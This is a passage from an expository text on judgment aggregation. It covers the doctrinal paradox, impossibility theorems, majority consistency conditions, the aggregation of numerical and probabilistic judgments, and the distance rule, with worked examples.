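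- If one winning coalition accepts p and another accepts q, the group accepts both, so it must also accept "p and q". The members who accept "p and q" are those in both coalitions, so the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins.
- Adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. If the winning coalition accepts "p and q" and a larger one accepts p, the group must accept p.
- For any coalition, either it wins or the rest of the group does, because the group must accept either p or "not p" but not both.

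Taking overlaps of winning coalitions repeatedly gives a smallest winning coalition, which is part of all the others. It can't be empty, since then every coalition would win. If it contained member 1 and someone else, member 1 alone wouldn't win, so everybody except member 1 would, but that coalition doesn't contain the smallest one. So the smallest winning coalition is one person, and the group accepts whatever that person accepts.

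Without neutrality, the result depends on how the propositions are connected. If a group votes on p, q, "p and q" and an unrelated proposition r, one member could dictate the first three answers while a majority decides r. An agenda is *totally blocked*, or path-connected, if a chain of implications leads from every answer to every other, where each step may rely on other answers on the agenda. A rule for such an agenda must be a dictatorship if it accepts every profile, always returns a complete and consistent set, respects unanimous judgments and satisfies independence, a result Mongin calls the canonical theorem. Nehring and Puppe proved one version, and Dokow and Holzman another. Rankings of three or more options form a totally blocked agenda, which makes Arrow's theorem a special case.

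The judges' agenda isn't totally blocked, because a "no" on the contract forces a "no" on the verdict, but a "no" never forces a "yes". The court can therefore avoid contradicting itself by answering "yes" to a proposition only if every judge does. If all the judges accept p and all accept q, then all accept "p and q". Dietrich and List proved that for agendas like this one, the only rules that meet the theorem's other requirements are oligarchies, in which a fixed group of members decides whenever it is unanimous and a default answer applies otherwise. If that group is the whole court, the rule is also anonymous. But in the three-judge case it gives (0,0,0), meaning no contract, no breach and no liability. No judge holds that view. Two of the three disagree with the finding on the contract, and two disagree with the finding on the breach.

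Even this possibility disappears if the judges also vote on the legal doctrine that the defendant is liable exactly when there was a contract and a breach. Suppose two judges both find no contract and no breach. One finds no liability and accepts the doctrine, while the other holds the defendant liable and rejects the doctrine. If the court accepts a proposition only when the judges unanimously accept it, it will reject all four. But the doctrine is true when there is no contract, no breach and no liability, so the court contradicts itself. Other default answers fail too. Mongin shows that the enlarged agenda is path-connected, which leaves only dictatorships.

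The canonical theorem also needs a second condition, because a few agendas allow a parity rule, which accepts a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it. Suppose a group with an odd number of members votes on p, q and "p exactly when q". The parity rule never produces a contradiction here. If three members' judgment sets are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), it gives (1,1,1), which is consistent, while majority voting gives (0,0,0), which isn't. The parity rule is anonymous and satisfies independence, but one more vote for a proposition can defeat it. Nehring and Puppe exclude such rules by requiring *monotonicity*, meaning that extra support never turns the group against a proposition. Dokow and Holzman instead exclude the agendas that permit them.

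### The dividing line for majority voting

Majority voting is safe for some agendas and not for others, and the test concerns small groups of answers. Call a set of answers a *smallest inconsistent set* if they can't all be right together but any one of them could be removed to make the rest consistent. The usual term is "minimally inconsistent". For the judges, one such set is "contract", "breach" and "not liable". Majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when some smallest inconsistent set has three or more members. Here is how the test works for several constraints, leaving out the trivial pair of "yes" and "no" to the same proposition:

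| Constraint | Smallest inconsistent sets | Can majorities contradict themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| No metro without a school | Metro yes, school no | No |
| Money for at most one of three projects | Yes to any two projects | No |
| Money for at most two of three projects | Yes to all three | Yes |
| Exactly one of three projects | Yes to any two; no to all three | Yes |
| Liable exactly when contract and breach | Contract, breach, not liable; liable, no contract; liable, no breach | Yes |
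| Ranking of a, b and c | a above b, b above c, c above a; the reverse cycle | Yes |

The safe cases are safe because two majorities of the same group always overlap. If the majority outcome is inconsistent, it must contain a smallest inconsistent set. Suppose that set has only two answers. More than half the members gave each of them, so at least one member gave both. That member's judgment set would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that every member obeys the constraint. Nor can the set be a single answer that is inconsistent on its own, since no member could have given it.

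For the other direction, take an inconsistent set of three or more answers that becomes consistent when any one is removed, and pick three of its answers. Suppose each of three members rejects a different one of these three and accepts the rest of the set. Each member is consistent because each leaves out one answer. But each picked answer has two supporters and every other answer has three, so the majority accepts the whole set. The same happens in a larger group split into three camps, each smaller than half the group.

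Nehring and Puppe called this condition the "median property". It holds exactly when the majority outcome of every three consistent sets is itself consistent. Majority voting is then safe for every odd number of members, and the consistent sets form a median space. The judges have four consistent sets, so there are four combinations of three different sets to check. Three of them pass. The one that fails is (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the judgments of the three judges in the example.

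The test is easy for a short list of propositions but can be very hard for long, complicated lists. Endriss and colleagues proved in 2012 that it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems.

If an agenda lacks the median property, replacing majority voting with another proposition-wise rule of the usual kind won't help. Nehring and Puppe proved that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying independence, neutrality and monotonicity can guarantee complete and consistent results only when the agenda has that property, in which case majority voting works too.

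A high enough threshold prevents contradictions but can leave some questions unanswered. Let k be the number of propositions in the largest minimal inconsistent set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any proposition is removed. The group can't contradict itself if it accepts only answers supported by more than (k−1)/k of its members. For the judges' agenda, k is 3, so an answer needs more than two-thirds support, which means at least 21 of 30 judges. The threshold depends on k, not on the total number of propositions. If ten propositions are linked only in threes, more than two-thirds support is enough for consistency, but guaranteeing that at least one member accepts every answer in the outcome takes more than 90%. In the three-judge case, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so the court would decide nothing.

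Even when the agenda allows a contradiction, the members' opinions may rule it out. By the same overlap argument, majority voting is safe if every smallest inconsistent set contains two answers that no member gives together. Dietrich and List call this condition value restriction. For the judges, a contradiction therefore requires all three of the ballots (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). If no judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, for example, the court's majorities will be consistent.

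### A consistent outcome that nobody holds

Passing the test guarantees only that the combined answer doesn't contradict itself. The museum vote without a budget limit passes because nothing links the propositions, but no member held the combined answer.

The same can happen with a constraint. Suppose a group of three can fund at most one of three projects, and the members vote (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each project loses by two votes to one, so the group funds nothing. This respects the budget, but every member voted to fund a project.

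Any two majorities overlap, so for any two answers in the majority outcome, some member gave both. This makes the outcome consistent when every contradiction is between two answers. But different members may have given different pairs, so the outcome may not be any one member's judgment set.

### When the members line up

In some groups, majority voting always returns a member's own set. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls the condition *unidimensional alignment*. It requires that the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who answer "yes" are on one side of all those who answer "no". The "yes" side may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another, but the order of the members must stay the same. Five judges might line up like this:

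| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| q | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| p and q | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The majority outcome is (1,0,0), meaning there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant isn't liable. This is what judge 3, in the middle, thinks.

When the judges line up this way, the majority agrees with the middle judge on every proposition. If the middle judge answers "yes", the judges who answer "yes" form an unbroken stretch that reaches one end of the line, so they include the middle judge and everybody on at least one side. That makes at least three of the five judges, or (n+1)/2 members in a group of any odd size n. The same reasoning applies if the middle judge answers "no". Since the middle member's set of answers obeys the constraint, so does the majority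 outcome, however complicated the constraint is. Proposition-wise majority voting therefore gives the same result as a representative-voter rule that copies the middle member.

With an even number of members, two people are in the middle. The majority shares any judgment these two agree on, and the vote is tied on everything else. List points out that the group can settle all the ties consistently by always siding with the same one of the two.

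Only the middle position works in this way. Any line that satisfies the condition also satisfies it in reverse, so a group that decided to copy the second person from the left couldn't tell from the ballots who that was. List also proved that majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule that gives consistent answers for all aligned profiles and leaves only tied propositions undecided.

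No ordering of the three judges in the doctrinal paradox aligns them. With judge 1 in the middle, the answers on the verdict run no, yes, no. With judge 2 in the middle, the answers on the breach run yes, no, yes, and with judge 3 in the middle, so do the answers on the contract. A group of three is aligned exactly when one member is never outvoted, which means that the majority outcome is that member's own set of judgments.

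In larger groups, alignment is sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority outcome. If three of five judges hold (1,1,1) and the others hold (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the judges can't be aligned, but the majority outcome is (1,1,1), which three of them hold.

An aligned group also avoids one problem with final votes, Ostrogorski's paradox, as long as members care equally about every proposition. If the propositions are ordered by how far along the line their support extends, with some reworded as negations where necessary, each member accepts an unbroken run of them from the same end. This is a strict form of Laffond and Lainé's single-switch condition, which rules out the paradox.

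### How demanding alignment is

Each proposition divides the line at at most one point, so m propositions divide it into at most m+1 stretches, and everyone in the same stretch holds the same judgment set. An aligned group voting on three unconnected propositions can therefore hold at most four of the eight possible sets. For the 28 propositions on the 1990 California ballot, the limit is 29 sets out of about 268 million.

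A large electorate won't meet this condition exactly. On the three environmental bonds in Los Angeles County, people cast all eight possible combinations of yes and no, and even the least common had almost 50,000 voters. The line that fits best runs from no bonds, through forests only and then forests and parks, to all three, and it covers about 79% of the voters who answered all three questions. That is a fairly strong pattern, but the proof requires every voter to fit the line, so the remaining 21% are enough to break the guarantee.

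Alignment is more plausible in a small or like-minded group. List suggests treating the line as a political spectrum on which each member has a position and each proposition has a threshold. For example, everyone to the left of a free-trade proposal's threshold might support it, while everyone to the right might oppose it. The members can disagree about every proposal as long as they agree on what dimension they disagree on. List mentions expert panels and ideologically well-structured societies as groups that may be homogeneous enough. List also notes that some theorists of deliberative democracy hope discussion can create such a structure where it is missing, though whether it does is an empirical question.

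The line can order the propositions instead of the members. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, give the example of a panel judging whether carbon dioxide emissions will rise dramatically, whether hurricanes will become twice as frequent, and whether the first would cause the second. They arrange the possible answers from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. If each panelist accepts an unbroken stretch of this list, majority voting is consistent. This condition is equivalent to alignment when everybody answers every question. When some panelists leave questions blank, it is weaker and guarantees only consistency.

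People may be on the left on economic questions and on the right on social ones, so List also considers a relaxed form of alignment, in which a group lines up separately on each of several unconnected topics. Majority voting is still consistent, because the middle member's view prevails on each topic and the topics can't conflict. But the middle member may differ from topic to topic, so the combined outcome may not match any member's view. If the museum, the school and the metro are unconnected, each is its own topic, and any group can line up on a single yes/no question. The three members then meet the relaxed condition, and the majority outcome is still (1,1,1).

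## What happens when the judgments are numbers or probabilities?

A panel that takes the median or the average of its members' estimates can contradict itself, just as a majority vote can. Dietrich and List show this with three experts who forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment (number of workers) and GDP (total output) for some future year. All three accept that GDP is productivity times employment.

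| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's estimates satisfy the constraint that GDP equals productivity times employment, but the panel's medians and averages do not. The median productivity and median employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The average productivity and average employment imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

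Medians and averages go wrong in different ways. With an odd number of members, each median is a figure that some member gave, but different medians may come from different members. Here the panel's median productivity and employment figures come from expert 3, and its median GDP figure comes from expert 1. An average is usually a figure that nobody gave, and none of the panel's three averages matches any expert's estimate.

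The gap between the two average GDPs is the covariance of the experts' productivity and employment estimates, which measures whether experts with higher estimates of one tend to have higher or lower estimates of the other. Expert 2, for example, is 16 thousand euros below the average on productivity and 9 million workers above it on employment. The covariance is the mean of the products of each expert's two differences from the average, (13 × −5 − 16 × 9 − 3 × 4)/3, or about −74 billion euros. The averages satisfy the product constraint only when the covariance is zero.

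When a group is estimating a single number, an answer that no member gave is often harmless. If two experts expect 25 and 39 million workers, 32 million is a sensible compromise. But averaging needs a meaningful scale. Dietrich and List point out that if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for earthquakes is arbitrary, an average of experts' estimates means little, because the two scales give different answers. The median only requires that judgments can be ranked from low to high, so it also works for grades such as A, B and C. It is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

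### A theorem that covers numbers

Dietrich and List's general model has a list of propositions, a set of values that members can assign to them, and a set of complete answers that count as consistent. The values can be yes or no, numbers, or grades. Members can also disagree about the constraint. For example, the panel could add a variable c that equals 1 if GDP is productivity times employment and 2 if some other formula holds, and each expert's other answers would have to fit the formula they chose.

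A problem is called "non-simple" if it has a set of three or more answers that are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one is removed. This feature also makes majority voting unsafe. The panel's medians are such a set, because productivity of 106 thousand euros, employment of 26 million and GDP of 2,900 billion can't all be right, but any two can.

For every non-simple problem, Dietrich and List prove that no rule meets six conditions. Four are familiar from yes/no judgments. The rule must accept every profile of consistent judgment sets, return a consistent set, treat members alike and satisfy independence. The other two are:

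- **Pairwise neutrality.** Suppose the members are split between two complete judgment sets, J and K. If the group adopts J when certain members support it and the rest support K, it must adopt K when those members support K and the rest support J.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity.** If a member switches to the group's answer, the group's answer stays the same.

The usual rules all fail somewhere:

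| Rule | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|
| Proposition-wise median | Consistency |
| Most common answer to each proposition | Consistency |
| Proposition-wise average | Consistency, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Most common complete judgment set | Independence |
| Distance rule | Independence |
| Dictatorship | Equal treatment of members |

Averaging fails reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose five members answer 10 and five answer 20, so the average is 15. If one member moves from 10 to 15, the average rises to 15.5, even though that member has only adopted the group's answer.

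The theorem therefore rules out averaging from the start, even for problems where averages are always consistent. Dietrich and List concede that reinforcement monotonicity and independence are the most contestable of the six conditions. For example, they see little reason for the panel's GDP figure to depend only on the experts' GDP estimates when the experts' views on productivity and employment also seem relevant. Their main argument for both conditions is that preventing strategic voting requires them.

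If the panel gives up reinforcement monotonicity, it can take the geometric mean of the three estimates of each quantity by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means, so the result always obeys the constraint if all the estimates are positive. The resulting forecast is about 102.3 thousand euros, 29.4 million workers and 3,004 billion euros, and the unrounded figures satisfy the constraint exactly. No expert holds this forecast. The method works because the constraint is a product, and it would break a constraint about sums. Claussen and Røisland likewise found, in *A quantitative discursive dilemma*, that whether a group can respect a formula linking its estimates depends on the form of the formula.

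### When the experts line up

As with yes/no judgments, the proposition-wise median is safe for an odd number of members if the members are aligned. For numbers, members are aligned if they can be ordered so that each quantity only rises or only falls along the order.

The three experts nearly meet this condition. Ordered from the lowest productivity estimate to the highest, they are experts 2, 3 and 1. Their employment estimates fall in that order, from 39 to 26 to 25 million, but their GDP estimates fall from 3,393 to 2,756 billion and then rise to 2,900 billion. If expert 1 had forecast 23 million workers, the resulting GDP estimate would have been 2,668 billion, and the GDP estimates would have fallen throughout. Expert 3 would then be in the middle on all three questions, so the medians would be expert 3's own forecast. The averages would still be inconsistent, because average productivity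 times average employment would be about 3,021 billion, while the average GDP estimate would be 2,939 billion.

Dietrich and List also consider a stricter condition, *comonotonicity*, under which the estimates of every quantity must rise in the same direction along the line. For any two experts, one then has estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. This might hold if the experts differed only in how optimistic they were about the economy. Comonotonicity makes other rules safe, such as taking the lowest estimate of each quantity, which gives the most pessimistic expert's estimates. If the panel is aligned but not comonotonic, the lowest estimates of productivity and employment can come from experts at opposite ends of the line.

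*Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits 2025) shows that comonotonicity also covers groups with an even number of members. If such a group always takes the higher of the two middle values, the values it takes all belong to the same member.

### Which constraints survive

Alignment depends on what the members happen to think. Smits also asked which arithmetic constraints are safe whatever they think:

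| Constraint | Averages | Proposition-wise median, odd group |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers have a fixed total | Safe | Safe |
| One number is larger than another | Safe | Safe |
| Three or more numbers have a fixed total | Safe | Can fail |
| One number is the sum of two others | Safe | Can fail |
| Two positive numbers have a fixed product | Can fail | Safe |
| One number is the product of two others | Can fail | Can fail |

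Averages preserve sums because the average of a total is the total of the averages. Suppose three members answer (1,4), (4,1) and (1,4). Each member's numbers add up to 5 and multiply to 4. The averages are 2 and 3, which still add up to 5 but multiply to 6.

If each member's two numbers must add up to a fixed total, the group's medians add up to it too. A member with a higher first number must have a lower second one, so the same person is in the middle on both. The same reasoning applies to two positive numbers with a fixed product.

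A third number can break the alignment even if the constraint is a simple sum. In Smits's example, three members answer (2,1,3), (2,3,5) and (1,3,4), where the third number is always the sum of the other two. The medians are 2, 3 and 4, but 2 and 3 sum to 5. When the answers are 0 or 1, a product constraint gives the judges' case, because "p and q" has the value 1 exactly when p times q is 1. The GDP example therefore has the same structure as the doctrinal paradox, but with larger numbers.

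Smits states that when two numbers must have a fixed product, their medians will also have that product whenever it is zero or positive. This also requires that the answers can't be negative. For example, the pairs (1,4), (4,1) and (−1,−4) all multiply to 4, but both medians are 1, so their product is 1. This problem doesn't count as non-simple in Dietrich and List's sense, since it involves only two propositions. So with numbers, unlike yes/no judgments, medians can be inconsistent even when no conflict involves three propositions.

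### Probabilities that don't add up

The fixed total matters most for probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and three members give these probabilities:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

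The medians add up to only 0.6, even though the group is certain that one of the outcomes will happen. The averages are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. But they give every outcome the same probability, while each member thinks one outcome is clearly more likely than the others.

The group could divide each median by their sum, 0.6, which also gives one third each. *Settling the Score* (2023) examines this rescaling for groups that divide a budget among several candidates. With three candidates, the resulting division is always Pareto optimal if the number of members is odd, but it may not be if the number is even and at least four. With four or more candidates, rescaling can overrule a unanimous opinion about one of them. Suppose three members all want to spend 40% of a budget on the library, and each wants to give the remaining 60% to a different one of three other projects.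 The medians are 40% for the library and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the library gets the whole budget.

### The geometry

A judgment set can be drawn as a point, with one axis for each proposition. The *convex hull* of the members' points is the smallest region that contains them all and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. For three members, it is usually a triangle with the members at its corners.

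The average always lies within the hull. If every member's judgment satisfies a constraint, the average does too, provided the points that satisfy the constraint form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fixed totals and spending limits define convex regions. A fixed product does not, since (1,4) and (4,1) each have a product of 4, but their average, (2.5,2.5), has a product of 6.25.

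On two propositions, the proposition-wise median of an odd group also lies within the hull. A vertical and a horizontal line through the median point divide the plane into four quarters. More than half the members are on or to the left of the vertical line, and more than half are on or below the horizontal one. These majorities overlap, so at least one member is in the lower-left quarter, including its edges. By the same argument, each of the other quarters contains a member. If the median point were outside the hull, some line through it would have all the members strictly on one side. But any line through that point leaves a whole quarter on the other side or on the line itself, and that quarter contains a member.

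Medians therefore respect any convex constraint that links only two propositions at a time, however many propositions there are. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, also notes an earlier result that the median of an odd group in the plane is Pareto optimal if members rank outcomes by straight-line distance.

With three propositions, the three majorities need not share a member, and the proposition-wise median can fall outside the hull. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). We can think of each voter as wanting to spend the whole budget on a different project. The proposition-wise median is (0,0,0), which spends nothing. The paper favors the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the members. The geometric median always lies within the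 hull, and in this example it is (1/3,1/3,1/3), an equal split.

Whether (0,0,0) or the equal split fits the voters better depends on how we measure distance. The total straight-line distance to the voters is 3 from (0,0,0) and about 2.45 from the equal split. If we instead add up the differences on each proposition, as Hamming distance does for yes/no answers, the totals are 3 and 4. Jia reports that the median's total straight-line distance is never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible, for any number of propositions and members. The stronger objection to (0,0,0) is that it spends nothing, although every voter wanted to spend the whole budget.

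The geometry also explains an earlier result about yes/no votes. Every yes/no judgment set is a corner of a square, cube or higher-dimensional cube, and no corner lies between other corners. A majority outcome is therefore within the hull only if some member holds it. On two propositions, an odd group's majority outcome is always within the hull, so some member always holds it. In the museum vote, the outcome (1,1,1) is outside the hull, so no member holds it.

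### Averaging yes and no

Averaging can also give a coherent answer where majority voting gives a contradictory one. The three judges' answers on the contract, the breach and liability were (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The averages for the three questions are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

These numbers are coherent as probabilities. If we picked a judge at random, there would be a 2/3 chance that they accepted the contract, a 2/3 chance that they accepted the breach and a 1/3 chance that they accepted both. Averages are coherent in this way for any group and any constraint, because they always describe a random choice among consistent judgment sets.

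The contradiction appears when the court rounds the numbers to yes or no. Rounding at one half turns 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 into yes, yes and no. The threshold that keeps supermajority voting consistent, (k − 1)/k, also prevents the contradiction here. If k answers can't all be right, at least one is wrong in every possible case, so their probabilities add up to at most k − 1 and can't all be above the threshold.

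Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, call this rounding "crispifying" and let the threshold vary between propositions. They suggest that a proposition's threshold should be at least as high as that of any proposition it implies. Otherwise a group could accept that it will snow but not that it will be cold, even though snow implies cold.

They also proved that for rules that count how many members reach a threshold, it makes no difference whether the group rounds before or after combining the answers. Suppose three members give a proposition probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The median is 0.6, which rounds to yes, and if the members round first, yes wins by two to one. Averages don't have this property. The average here is about 0.43, which rounds to no, so a group that averages can reject a proposition that most of its members consider likely.

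### Linear pooling

*Linear opinion pooling* gives each member a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities. The weights add up to 1, and the group's probability for an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

The ordinary average gives every member the weight 1/n. If the members' probabilities are coherent, so is the result.

Under mild conditions, linear pooling is the only way to combine probabilities one event at a time. Suppose exactly one of the outcomes A, B and C will happen. Let a be the list of the members' probabilities for A, and b and c the lists for B and C. We require independence, meaning that the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the list for that outcome. We also require that if every member is certain of something, the group is certain of it too.

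1. If every member gives an outcome zero probability, they are all certain that it won't happen, so the group also gives it zero.
2. The group's three probabilities must add up to 1. If members shift probability from B to A and leave C alone, the group's probability for C stays the same, so its total for A and B does too.
3. Suppose the members shift all of B's probability to A. The group's probability for A is now what its probabilities for A and B added up to before.
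4. The same reasoning with a set to zero shows that the group treats A and B in the same way. So there is a single function D, and D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b).
5. A function with this property whose values stay between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1, because the group is certain when everybody is.

McConway and Wagner proved results of this kind in the early 1980s for agendas that include every combination of the events under discussion. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, extended them to more realistic agendas. A panel may want the probabilities of a blizzard and of an interest-rate rise, but not of "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". Dietrich and List think independence is also more plausible when such combined events are left out, because it would be odd to work out the probability of this one while ignoring what members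 think about blizzards and interest rates. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) gives a similar result for every agenda that isn't nested. A nested agenda is a chain in which each proposition implies the next, such as "more than 10 cm of rain" and "more than 5 cm of rain".

Dietrich and List found that the agendas that force linear pooling of probabilities are exactly those on which the corresponding conditions force dictatorship for yes/no judgments. This is because a weighted average of 0s and 1s is guaranteed to be 0 or 1 only if one member has all the weight. With probabilities, members can share the weight, but the group's answer will then usually differ from every member's.

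The weights must also be the same for every event, so an expert can't count for more on the subject they know best. If a panel took one member's probability of 0.7 for rain and another member's 0.8 for no rain, its probabilities would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

### Losing an agreed independence

Linear pooling can discard a judgment that all the members share. Suppose two members agree that events p and q are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. One member gives each event a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8. The first member therefore gives a probability of 0.04 to both events happening, and the second gives 0.64.

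The averages are 0.5 for p, 0.5 for q and 0.34 for "p and q". If p and q were independent for the group, the last figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Independence fails here for the same reason as in the GDP example, because it is a constraint on a product and averaging does not generally preserve products. The gap of 0.09 is again the covariance of the members' estimates.

Geometric pooling instead takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each complete possibility and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example, each of the four combinations of p and q gets 0.25, so the events stay independent. But geometric pooling isn't proposition-wise. In footnotes to their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List cite results showing that when the agenda includes every combination of events, no proposition-wise rule except a dictatorship can always preserve the members' agreement that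 events are independent.

It isn't obvious that the group should preserve its members' shared judgments of independence. Suppose p and q are heads on two tosses of a bent coin, and the members disagree about which way it is bent. Each member thinks the tosses are independent, because each is sure of the coin's bias. Somebody who thought either member equally likely to be right would treat heads on the first toss as evidence for the member who expects heads. That person would give two heads a probability of 0.34, which is also the answer from linear pooling.

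The two methods also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose both members learn that p is true. Their probabilities for q stay at 0.2 and 0.8, so linear pooling after they learn this gives 0.5. If they had pooled first and then updated on p, the group's probability for q would be 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Geometric pooling gives 0.5 in either order. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists linear pooling's dependence on order as one of the main objections to it, along with the loss of independence.

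But geometric pooling, unlike linear pooling, has the problem that its answer depends on how the group divides up the possibilities. For the three members in the table of probabilities, geometric pooling gives A, B and C one third each, so "A or B" has a probability of about 67%. If the members instead pool their probabilities for just two possibilities, "A or B" and C, then "A or B" gets about 71%.

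*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes to O'Hagan and colleagues the result that no formula avoids both problems. It also describes a reply by the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek that the pooled probabilities aren't any single person's beliefs, so they need not behave as a person's beliefs should. This is a reasonable defense of a pool that doesn't update as a person would, but a weaker one of medians that add up to 0.6. A group that used those medians to set insurance premiums, for example, would charge too little to cover the claims it knows are coming.

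A group's opinion can also be a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys methods of this kind, which are based on imprecise probabilities, along with linear and multiplicative pooling. If the group kept both assignments from the two members who disagreed about p and q, its set would contain one assignment that gives each event a probability of 0.2 and another that gives each 0.8. The events are independent under both assignments, and a member holds each one. But the group still has to choose between them if its decision depends on which is right.

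## How can a group reach a consistent answer that no member need hold?

A court or committee that has to act usually needs one consistent set of answers. Majority voting on each proposition can give it a contradictory set, and the impossibility theorems leave little hope for other proposition-wise rules. But a group can still reach a consistent set without copying a member's if it gives up independence, that is, if it lets the votes on one proposition affect its answer to another. It can search for the consistent set that best fits everybody's answers, or it can vote on some of the propositions and deduce the rest.

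### The distance rule

The distance rule returns the consistent set with the fewest total disagreements with the members. Write J₁, …, Jₙ for the members' judgment sets and d for the Hamming distance. For each consistent set J, the group works out

D(J) = d(J, J₁) + d(J, J₂) + … + d(J, Jₙ)

and adopts the set with the smallest D(J). It could count agreements instead. Let N(a) be the number of members who give the answer a, such as "yes to the museum". If J consists of the answers a₁, …, aₘ, its total support is

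S(J) = N(a₁) + N(a₂) + … + N(aₘ),

and the group adopts the set with the largest S(J). The two versions always give the same result. The n members give nm answers to the m propositions, and each answer either agrees or disagrees with J, so D(J) = nm − S(J).

*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) lists several names for the distance rule: "median rule", "prototype", "maximum weighted agenda rule" and "simple scoring rule". For rankings, it is the Kemeny rule. "Median rule" is the most confusing name, because Dietrich and List use it for the proposition-wise median, which can return a contradiction. The distance rule can't, because it only considers consistent sets.

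The majority outcome has the smallest total distance of any set, so the distance rule returns it whenever it is consistent. Overturning a majority raises the total by its margin, which is one disagreement for a 2–1 majority and nine for a 13–4 majority. If the constraint excludes the majority outcome, the rule reaches a consistent set by overturning the majorities with the smallest combined margin. With an even number of members, a vote can tie, and either answer then adds the same distance, so the rule may return several sets.

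The result doesn't depend on counting every disagreement equally. Each pair of options can have its own fixed positive weight, with the distance between two people being the total weight of the pairs on which they differ. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021) proved in *Is the preference of the majority representative?* that the majority preference, taken pair by pair, has the smallest total distance to the voters under any such measure. Under any other kind of distance, there are cases where the majority preference doesn't have the smallest total.

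### A ranking that nobody submitted

An example from Brams and colleagues has three voters who rank four options as bacd, cabd and dabc, from best to worst. A ranking of four options answers six yes/no questions:

| | a above b | b above c | c above d | a above c | a above d | b above d | Distance from abcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bacd | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cabd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
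| dabc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 in total |

Every vote is two to one, and together the majorities give the ranking abcd. This ranking is consistent, so the distance rule returns it, although nobody submitted it or even ranked a first. Of the submitted rankings, bacd has the smallest total distance, 7, and the other two have totals of 8 and 9.

The first three columns repeat the museum ballots. Each voter disagrees with the ranking abcd on one adjacent pair, but two of the three voters agree with it on each such pair. A majority ranking that no voter holds requires at least four options. With three, a majority ranking of abc needs a majority for a above b and a majority for b above c. These majorities overlap, so at least one voter ranks the options abc.

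### When the majorities conflict

In the contract case, the majority outcome is inconsistent, so the distance rule has to overturn something. The legal doctrine allows four sets, and Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation*, give their distances from the three judges, who hold the first three in that order:

| Possible answer (contract, breach, liable) | Distance to judge 1 | To judge 2 | To judge 3 | Total | Majorities it overturns |
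|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Verdict |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Breach |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Contract |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Contract and breach |

The three sets that the judges submitted tie for first place because each overturns a single 2–1 majority. The rule avoids the contradiction but doesn't determine whether the defendant is liable, so the court needs a tie-break.

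The distance rule often gives larger courts a single answer. Suppose three of seven judges hold (1,1,1), two hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0). The contract and the breach each pass by 5–2, and liability fails by 4–3. Reversing the majority on liability adds one disagreement, while reversing it on the contract or the breach adds three, so the distance rule returns (1,1,1) and the defendant is liable.

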